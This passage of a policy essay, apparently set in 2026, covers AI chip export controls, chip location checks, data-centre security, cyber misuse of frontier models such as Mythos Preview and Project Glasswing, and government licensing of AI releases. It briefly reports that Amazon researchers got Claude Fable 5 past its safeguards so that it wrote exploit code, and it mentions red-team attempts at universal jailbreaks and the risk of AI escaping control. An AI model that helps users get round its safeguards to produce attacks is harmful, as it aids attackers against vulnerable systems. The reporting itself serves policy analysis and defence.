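Suppose also that the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking, so that China can supply itself in 2033 instead of 2038. If AGI arrives in 2028, the United States gains six months of lead, and China's new factories come too late to matter. If AGI arrives in 2035, China already has a supply that nobody can cut off, whereas without the controls it would still depend on chips that Washington could withhold.

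It is uncertain when China will become self-sufficient in AI chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine, which had not yet produced a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Mass production would take longer. ASML took almost two decades to get from its first prototype to chips on sale, although China should be quicker because it knows the method works and can hire people who have used it. In the meantime, China can make more chips with DUV machines, but Huawei's output in 2026 is still a few percent of Nvidia's.

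These dates are a reason to support the controls for anyone who expects AGI before about 2030. For someone who expects it in 2040, a ban on selling chips to China has a drawback, because it gives China a reason to build its own chip industry, whereas a ban on selling the machines that make chips makes that industry harder to build. That person could consistently want to sell China older chips while tightening the controls on lithography.

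### Are the controls up for trade?

Export controls gain time only if governments keep them in place, and China has found a way to put pressure on those governments. Ganglani (2026), in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*, reports that China began to require licences for exports of several rare-earth materials in April 2025. The resulting shortages threatened factories in the United States and Europe. Later that year, the United States and China suspended some of their controls as part of a trade truce, which now runs until 10 January 2027. Scott Kennedy, a specialist on the Chinese economy quoted by Ganglani, thinks the dispute has moved from tariffs to export controls.

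This supports critics who say the controls have become bargaining chips. Trump himself came close to saying so when he suggested, according to ABC News, that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions linked to Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. But the administration issued the November rule only days before a summit, and a government that cared only about a trade deal would have waited.

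The summit left the dispute over chips unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures, and China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to end in late November (China Money Network, *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties*, 2026). If Washington relaxes the new rule in return for minerals, Chinese labs could regain much of their offshore computing power within months.

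Congress is trying to make such trades harder. Three bills were close to becoming part of the annual defence bill in early December:

- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips of the class of Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way of checking where advanced chips are.
- The Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on equipment for Chinese chipmakers.

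On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach them (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). None of the three bills was yet law. The administration already refuses to sell Blackwell chips to China, so the first bill's main effect would be to stop a president from offering them in negotiations. The bill would still allow H200 sales case by case. By the TPP measure, an H200 has a little under half the processing power of Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, so a buyer with plenty of electricity could make up some of the difference by buying more H200s.

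### Checking where a chip is

*Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes chip smuggling as large-scale and calls location checks a leading proposal for enforcing export controls. The Chip Security Act would allow these checks to be made through inspections of data centres, statements by companies, or "pings", in which a chip signals its location, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

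One way to build a ping relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so:

greatest possible distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. It could be in southern Malaysia but not in China, whose nearest territory is roughly 1,900 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least about 12 milliseconds. An owner can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near. A slow reply doesn't show where the chip is, because the network may be busy. The proof fails if somebody extracts the chip's secret key and puts it in another machine close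 to the server.

Inspectors could check serial numbers. If a tenth of the chips in a large data centre are missing, a random check of 30 has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If only one chip in a hundred is missing, the chance falls to 26 percent. Inspections therefore work best against large-scale diversion, provided the owner can't borrow chips from another site for the day. A statement by the company is the easiest check but the weakest, since a smuggler can lie.

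The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who is co-sponsoring the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not confirm his account. It already offers a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in (Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026). But the tool reports to the chips' owner, so it doesn't help much when the owner is the suspect.

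Location checks can't show who is using a chip or for what. A chip in Malaysia that trains a model for a Chinese company would pass, so officials would also need records of the real customer. Records of how many chips worked together and for how long could reveal a big training run, but not whether the model will be used to write advertisements or plan cyberattacks. Chips sold before the requirement might not support location checks, and a chip that stops responding might be broken, switched off or smuggled into China. The requirement could also hurt sales. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025 over suspected "backdoors" in the H20, and other governments may hesitate to buy chips that send location data to the US government.

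### Building data centres in the Gulf

Chips can be at risk even when governments know where they are. The Gulf states attract AI companies with money, energy and quick permission to build. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, enough to run about 2.5 million chips at roughly two kilowatts each, including cooling and networking. Supporters say such projects tie the Gulf to American technology and keep Huawei out, but the host government controls the land, the power supply and who can enter, and the sites are within easy range of an Iranian attack.

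In March 2026, Amazon said that drones had directly struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged another in Bahrain. It reported structural damage, loss of power, and water damage from firefighting, and advised customers to move their work to other regions. Amazon's account is evidence of the damage, but not of why the drones hit those buildings. The sites provided ordinary cloud services, and no public evidence suggests that they held a frontier lab's newest models.

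The attacks still matter for AI because a simple attack drone costs tens of thousands of dollars, while a data centre that uses a gigawatt costs tens of billions. Attackers don't have to reach the chips, because they can target the cooling equipment and transformers, which usually stand outside. Concrete walls can protect a server hall from small drones, but a site this large can't bury everything that keeps it running, and air-defence missiles may cost far more than the drones they shoot down.

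The laws of war offer data centres uncertain protection. They forbid attacks on civilian property unless it makes an effective contribution to military action. Cloud companies often serve banks and armed forces from the same region, so an enemy may claim that a commercial data centre is a legitimate target. Keeping military work in separate buildings would weaken that claim.

### Power, insiders and the number of sites

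Data centres at home face less danger from the air but also depend on the electricity supply. In 2013 gunmen fired on the Metcalf substation in California and disabled 17 transformers. The grid operator avoided a major blackout by rerouting power, but it would be harder to reroute enough for a campus that uses as much electricity as a city. Large transformers can take years to replace. Spare transformers, connections to more than one substation and on-site generators all help, though gas generators still depend on the pipeline.

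Insiders can steal from a data centre or sabotage it. A technician might steal chips and sell them, attach a device that copies data, or change the settings of the cooling system. Cameras and careful inventories make this harder, as do the vetting and two-person rules that protect model weights. But vetting is more difficult abroad, where American officials may not be able to see an applicant's records and the host government can pressure its own citizens.

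Spreading chips over more sites protects them against bombs and power cuts but makes theft of the model weights more likely if each site holds a copy. For example, if each of ten sites independently has a 2 percent chance of theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent.

A lab with a single site has only a 2 percent chance of theft, but one successful attack could stop all its work. The same attack on a lab with ten equal sites would remove a tenth of its computing power. A lab can avoid much of this trade-off by keeping its newest weights at a few well-guarded sites at home and running older models, whose theft would matter less, in the Gulf and elsewhere. This becomes harder if foreign customers want the best models nearby, or if an electricity shortage at home pushes the largest training runs abroad.

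## Can advanced AI be kept from criminals and terrorists?

Labs and governments can keep dangerous AI away from criminals and terrorists, but so far only briefly. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because it was so good at hacking. By early November anyone could download a Chinese model of about the same ability. Seven months is long enough to fix many flaws in well-maintained software, but much too short to prepare for an engineered disease.

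### Many opponents with little to lose

A state that wants to lead in AI needs hundreds of thousands of chips, and it has cities, armies and trade that a rival can threaten. A criminal gang may need only a few chips, and the police may not know who its members are. Hendrycks and colleagues propose restraining governments with threats but denying terrorists the means to attack, because terrorists are less predictable.

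The number of possible attackers matters too. As an invented example, suppose each group able to carry out a catastrophic attack has a 0.1 percent chance of doing so in a given year. With 100 such groups, the chance of at least one attack that year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10 percent. If AI raises the number of groups to 1,000 and each group's chance stays the same, the chance of at least one attack rises to about 63 percent.

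Criminals also don't need the best model. A seven-month lag matters to an army that expects to face a better-equipped enemy, but a gang that extorts money from hospitals attacks computers that may not have been updated in years. Last year's model may be good enough for that.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. They think AI could help a similar group carry out a far deadlier attack, and point out that some models already beat experts on virology tests. But Aum had also tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin, and failed despite having money and trained scientists. The danger therefore depends on whether a model can supply practical laboratory skill, which written tests don't measure.

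Rival states have a reason to cooperate on keeping advanced AI from terrorists. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its enriched uranium and chemical weapons because neither government wanted terrorists to get them. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that Washington and Beijing will come to see a similar shared interest in securing AI chips.

### Chips, weights and safeguards

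The nonproliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy* tries to stop terrorists at three points:

- Chips: sellers would need a licence that names the buyer, and owners would report every resale. Inspectors would check that the chips were still there and watch the destruction of old ones. Chips could also need regular electronic permission to keep working.
- Weights: labs would protect them well enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees, though not a superpower. Governments would agree to ban the publication of any model as capable as an expert virologist.
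- Safeguards: developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests and filter both questions and answers. Virologists could get fuller access by proving who they are. Governments would test the safeguards, and developers would be partly liable for catastrophic misuse.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. The comparison works fairly well for training a frontier model, which takes a huge number of chips that few companies can make. It fails once the model exists, because anyone who has the model's weights can copy them for almost nothing, which is impossible with uranium. The computing power needed for a given AI task also shrinks from year to year, unlike the amount of uranium in a bomb, which doesn't shrink much.

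Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training one. A model of 2 terabytes, the size Dean assumed for a frontier lab's weights, would fit in the memory of 16 Nvidia H200s, or two ordinary servers. The American limit on serving Chinese companies from one data centre is equivalent to about 760 of these chips. Export controls designed to hold back a national AI industry will therefore hardly affect a gang, which could rent two servers by the hour. Hendrycks and colleagues call publicly released weights "irreversibly proliferated", like a published recipe for a biological weapon, which is a better comparison for weights than uranium.

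### Mythos Preview and the head start for defenders

Mythos Preview was the first big test of whether a lab could give defenders a dangerous ability before attackers had it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not release the model to the public. Instead, it gave access to Apple, Google, Microsoft and other launch partners, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, and offered them up to $100 million in free use.

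Outsiders disagreed about how exceptional Mythos Preview was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and put the model about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to 13 months. Most of these benchmarks measure exploitation, or turning a known flaw into a working attack.

The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws is weaker. In May, 21 large organisations reported more than three and a half times as many serious flaws as in 2025, but companies were also spending much more on looking for them. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false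 alarms and was better at identifying which flaws were serious.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare providers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards. A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic itself released one, Claude Fable 5, which the US government forced it to withdraw for almost three weeks that month. Separate AI systems check requests to Fable 5 and pass those about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Approved defenders got Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model without the hacking safeguards.

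The public therefore waited only nine weeks for a model of this class, but Anthropic continued to restrict the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic reported that outside testers found no universal way round the safeguards in more than 1,000 hours of trying, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Safeguards like these can work only on a model that stays on its developer's servers.

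### More reports than repairs

Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox. But Anthropic acknowledged in May that people could not check and repair flaws as fast as AI found them. Volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that companies rely on, and some of them asked Anthropic to slow down.

As of 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects, which had patched 97 of them (Openwall, 2026). By 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard listed 5,087 flaws reported and 629 patched (Anthropic, 2026). The projects had patched about 100 flaws a month between those dates, and at that rate the remaining 4,458 would take almost four years. The true backlog is smaller, because some reports will prove to be duplicates or mistakes.

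The security company VulnCheck judges Glasswing more harshly in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said that 19 of the 34 reports he had analysed described no vulnerability, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). But Cornelißen points out in *Glasswing* (2026) that these counts omit the repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco make in their own products. The project has probably achieved more than VulnCheck's figure suggests, but even Anthropic's numbers support the complaint that repairs are far behind discoveries.

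### The attacks of autumn 2026

Attacks by people using AI increased despite the head start. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers combined automated hacking tools with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new.

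Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is at least eight times the earlier rate. Investigators think many of the breaches involved AI, but the count doesn't show how many. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (2026).

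These attacks don't show that Glasswing failed. Its main purpose was to find unknown flaws, and it could do little for organisations that had neglected known ones. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early November the NCSC had still not seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Glasswing may have helped to prevent such a rise, or attackers may not have needed new flaws. Weaker models were enough for the rise in attacks, which began before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese model that matched Mythos 5, became public on 4 November.

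More capable attacks may follow. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC told organisations on 1 December to reassess their risk after two AI models solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test. The test contained no deliberately planted flaw. If open-weight models stay about half a year behind the leading models in hacking, criminals could have that ability by mid-2027.

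### How long can a restriction last?

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less useful to attackers by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data before publishing it. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning, which may explain why removing the material had limited effect. A developer can't remove that general skill without making the model worse for ordinary programmers. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further on the missing material.

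Restrictions weaken as models become cheaper to run as well. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. For a task that costs $1,000 to run today, roughly what the open-weight model GLM-5.3 needed to build one working attack on Firefox:

cost in one year = $1,000 ÷ 13 ≈ $77

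cost in two years = $1,000 ÷ 13² ≈ $6

As models become cheaper to run, an attack worth trying against one bank this year could become worth trying against thousands of small businesses. Training a model will remain far beyond a gang's means. How fast running costs fall also depends on the task. Epoch AI found that the cost of answering a PhD-level science question fell about 750-fold in under 18 months, and the cost of hacking could fall faster or slower than the average.

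### Should developers publish their weights?

Open-weight models help defenders who are not on a lab's list of partners. A small water company can run one on its own computers to search its software for flaws without showing the code to anyone. The security start-up AISLE claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Researchers can also examine an open model's internals and repeat each other's experiments, which is hard with a model they can reach only through a company's servers.

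Supporters of open weights also worry about the power that comes from controlling access to AI. Under Glasswing, one company, in consultation with the US government, decides which hospitals and banks get the best protection. Nobody can take an open model away from a foreign country or from a critic of the government.

But the developer of an open model can't see what people do with it, ban a dangerous user or repair a safeguard after release. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that openness favours attackers where defences are slow to update. An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw in a power grid, so the defenders have to find and repair them all. The researchers accept that frequently updated software, such as Chrome, is more resilient.

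The case against publishing open-weight models is more convincing for biology than for hacking. Defenders can use an open hacking model to repair their own systems, and attackers already have similar models, so another one adds less danger. The first public model with an expert virologist's practical skill would give many people a dangerous ability they now lack, and nobody could withdraw the model after its release. A ban on publishing such models would barely affect most users, but governments would have to agree on how to test for that skill. They would also need China's support, because the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

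### What can defenders do with a few months?

In cyber defence, a head start of a few months can be enough if someone is responsible for the software and updates install automatically. Open-source developers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found. Releasing a patch shortens the time available, because attackers can work out the flaw from it, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox, and use it against anyone who hasn't updated. Many hospitals and power stations update slowly because they can't easily shut their systems down and some of their software comes from companies that no longer exist. They would do better to use a head start to disconnect vulnerable machines from the internet, keep backups and require a second form of identification at login.

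Biosecurity needs much more time. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were exceptionally fast, reached the public about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. Amodei says a drug usually takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation. Researchers also can't prepare a specific vaccine against a virus that nobody has made yet. In a few months, governments could stockpile masks, test sewage for unfamiliar diseases and get more DNA synthesis companies to screen their customers. Improving ventilation and setting up factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine would take years.

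Anthropic once blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but when it launched Fable 5, it sent most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model. This hinders legitimate scientists, and Anthropic planned to give some of them fuller access after checking who they are. If a competitor publishes an equally capable model without such limits, the restriction will mostly inconvenience honest researchers.

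## Should governments license, direct or own frontier AI development?

The US government can already decide when the most capable American models reach the public, although Congress has never passed a law to license them. In June 2026 the government made Anthropic withdraw two models for almost three weeks and got OpenAI to limit the launch of another to a small group of customers. Some people want to replace this improvised control with a law, and others expect the state to take over frontier AI altogether. The case for letting the government block dangerous releases is much stronger than the case for a single national project, which would alarm China more and put far more power in a few hands.

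### From voluntary tests to a national project

The Trump administration's official policy is voluntary testing, under which officials examine a new model if the company agrees, and the company decides whether to release it.

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed compulsory testing modelled on the rules of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers. Independent testers would examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would look for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release only on those grounds, with protections against political favouritism. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse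 Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. The suspicion is reasonable, because a big lab can afford compliance more easily than a small one, but the threshold would exempt start-ups that train smaller models.

The consultancy Gladstone AI wants the labs to stay private but have the state help with security and staff vetting. This would give the government more influence than it may seem to, because an agency that controls clearances can stop a project by refusing them.

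Leopold Aschenbrenner goes furthest, predicting a national effort that he calls "The Project". He imagines something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin rather than literal nationalisation, with the leading labs' researchers working together at a secure site. When the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, it asked Congress for multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for priority in getting supplies. "Manhattan Project" can therefore mean either public money for competing companies or one laboratory under state direction.

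Other people want public ownership for economic reasons. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Adam Thierer, a critic of the idea, describes their proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own half of each large AI company, and Trump administration officials have reportedly discussed taking shares or part of the profits. A government could own half of a lab without directing its research, and it could decide which models a lab may release without owning any of it. Ownership matters for safety mainly because it gives the government a financial reason to approve a lab's models.

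### The summer of 2026

On 21 May Trump rejected an order on advanced AI hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. He signed an order on 2 June that the lobbying firm BGR describes as a scaled-back version in its analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of hacking ability. Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order explicitly states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence.

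On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had launched both models three days earlier. American export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner as an export even when both people are in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of export controls of its kind.

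Commerce gave Anthropic no details in writing. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could write the same code.

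Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

If Anthropic's tests are right, the withdrawal gave very little protection, because an attacker could have used a weaker model instead. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but Commerce has published no evidence against it. According to Anthropic, Commerce's testing centre, CAISI, found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. A regulator could still reasonably suspend a three-day-old model while it checked an alarming report, but there was no published standard for doing so and no deadline for a decision.

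OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on the day of Anthropic's partial reprieve. At the government's request, the company first released the model to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not expected the government to approve each customer or to limit the launch to around 20 partners. OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. News came on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

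Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), written for Lawfare. In the Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that no single step created a licence, but the government was now setting the standard, choosing who got early access and deciding when the public could follow. He adds that after the action against Anthropic, other labs had good reason to treat a request as an order. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026), published in June.

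An article in Just Security argues that the courts would quickly stop a mandatory system that no statute authorized. But the Anthropic dispute lasted 19 days, and a lab that sues may have to ask the same officials to clear its next model. Conner's description fits the launch of GPT-5.6 well. Outsiders can't tell whether it fits later launches, because the government has kept the rules secret.

### What is still secret?

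The White House finished its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline and showed it to companies three days later. It decided not to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The AI Now Institute names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that may know the details.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. The government handed over 132 pages that month, but these revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). On 30 October it withheld another 60 pages in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that these include the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. The public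 still doesn't know which models the framework covers, who the trusted partners are, or what legal authority the government claims. Conner also asks whether labs may share covered models with allied governments.

Some of this secrecy makes sense. If officials published their hacking test, developers could train models to score low on it. But publishing the list of trusted partners, or a statement of the government's legal powers, wouldn't help anyone carry out a cyberattack. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Fortune (2026), called the decision "baffling" and objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Secrecy also favours big companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Those developers can't prepare for a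 review whose terms they haven't seen.

The public may also be learning less about the models. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI, the Commerce Department's evaluators, to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do, according to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). CAISI has published at least one assessment since then, of China's Kimi K3, with its British counterpart.

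### Is frontier AI like the Manhattan Project?

Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025 (Gibbons, 2026). The comparison with the Manhattan Project is least accurate about money. In its peak year the project cost about 0.4 percent of the American economy, and the same share today would be roughly $125 billion. By Stanford's count, private investment in American AI is already more than twice that, although the count covers far more than frontier labs. The government had to pay for the bomb because no company would have built it for profit. *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (Poneman, 2024) points out that with AI the leading developers, the intellectual property and the money are all private.

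A national project could merge the three or more American companies that now train frontier models, but it wouldn't have a monopoly. Chinese labs follow some months behind, and anyone can download the weights of the best Chinese models. In 1942, by contrast, Washington could gather most of the scientists and factories needed to build an atomic bomb into one programme.

A government AI project could hide its newest model and methods, but not its existence. The Manhattan Project hid whole towns, although Soviet spies still got in and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Fable 5, by contrast, comes from an industry with hundreds of millions of customers and data centres that satellites can see.

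A state monopoly on AI would do much more harm to civilians than the one on atomic energy, because consumers had no use for a bomb. Congress put atomic energy under federal control in 1946 and barred companies from owning reactors until 1954, when it allowed them to do so under licence. Businesses and hospitals already depend on AI, so a similar monopoly would take away tools they use every day. The historian Adam Tooze makes a related point in Caixin's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* ("No, the AI race is not today's 'Manhattan Project'", 2026). He thinks the comparison gives a sanitised picture of a technology that grew out of search engines and advertising.

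The Manhattan Project had a clear finish line, a working bomb, which it tested in July 1945. No test would show that a country had finished building AGI, and a better model would probably follow within months. The Harvard economist Jason Furman thinks that being first will matter only in some areas, while AI that escapes human control would be everyone's problem, as Sweet (2026) reports in *Who’ll win AI race?*

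The Manhattan Project also shows that a country can misjudge its rival. American scientists feared a German bomb, but Hitler had decided against a crash programme in June 1942, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022). The Americans didn't know this, and they carried on even after Germany had surrendered. In July 1945, 70 scientists signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb before Japan had refused to surrender, but it never reached him. A secret AI project would need outsiders who could keep checking whether the original reason for it was still true.

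Gibbons finds the nuclear comparison useful in a different way. An American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company alone can release a model that might eventually help somebody harm millions of people. She thinks both arrangements place too much responsibility on one person. But unlike a bomb, which does its damage when its owner uses it, a released model can cause harm later, when strangers use it. Two experts she quotes see no nuclear counterpart to releasing a general capability that anyone can use and improve. Aircraft certification is a better precedent for that problem than the government bomb project at Los Alamos. Amodei accepts that the most powerful systems may one day resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes, and he would then want stricter rules.

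### What government control could achieve

Labs probably can't keep out the most capable foreign spies on their own. That justifies the government helping to secure the labs, but the government can do that without choosing what they build.

A government could also solve problems that competing companies can't. A lab that holds back a dangerous model loses customers to one that releases its own, and a rule that binds both removes the incentive to release first. Common standards would help too. When Amazon got around Fable 5's safeguards, the industry had no agreed way to judge how serious that was. Anthropic and several partners have since proposed scoring such techniques on how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. Amazon's technique would score very low on the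 first of these if weaker models could do the same work. A regulator could require every lab to use such a scale, and could itself intervene only when a technique scores above a set level.

Another argument for government involvement is democratic authority. If AI could shift the balance of power between states, it is hard to defend leaving the decisions to a few unelected executives. But Gibbons's comparison also counts against a national project, because handing every frontier model to the president would move power from several competing executives to one person who already controls the nuclear arsenal. Laws passed by Congress and open to challenge in court would answer the democratic objection better than presidential control.

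### Innovation and the risk of a single failure

Thierer's main objection is that nobody knows in advance which ideas will work. Companies find out by competing, whereas a government that owned AI would have to pick the firms and technical approaches itself. The history of OpenAI's o1 model partly supports this. In 2024 o1 showed that letting a model reason at length made it much better, and rivals soon built their own versions. A single government project might have found this too, but if its managers had dismissed the idea, there would have been no competitor to try it.

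His argument is weaker against testing. The risk consultancy RANE (2026) warns that limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. A 30-day review would delay customers' access by a month at most, and the lab could keep using the model for its own research. Allowing internal use protects the American lead but leaves a serious gap in the order. The order covers only hacking ability and only models that a company plans to release, so a lab could automate AI research internally without triggering a review.

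Merging the labs could make AI either safer or more dangerous. Suppose each of five labs has a 5 percent chance of making a disastrous mistake:

chance that at least one lab makes it = 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23 percent

If five labs each had an independent 5 percent chance of making a serious mistake, the chance that at least one would do so is about 23 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single project. One project is therefore much safer if a single mistake is enough to ruin everybody, as it might be with an uncontrollable superintelligence. But if sound labs can catch and repair another lab's mistake, disaster requires all five to fail together. The chance of that would be less than one in three million, though the true risk would be higher because labs use similar methods and would share some blind spots. Amazon's researchers found a weakness in Fable 5, which a different company developed, whereas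 a single secret project would have no comparable outside researchers to check it.

Chinese officials can see commercial labs as companies seeking profit, but a national project under military guard would look to them like a bid for dominance, which supporters of deterrence by sabotage think rivals should attack. In the simplest version of the racing model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, where nobody knows how capable anyone is, merging five companies into two national projects would make the race safer by dividing the number of teams by 2.5. But if the merger also raised enmity between teams from 0.4 to its maximum of 1, the whole gain would be lost, because enmity would have grown by the same factor.

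### Who would control the controllers?

Even a licensing power can be abused. Conner describes a president who secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but excludes the Democratic National Committee. A president could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. The James Madison Institute adds that a government able to block a lab's revenue can demand concessions unrelated to safety, including limits on model outputs.

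The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic when it acted against Fable 5. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that this dispute was the real motive. No public evidence proves that, but secrecy makes the suspicion hard to dispel.

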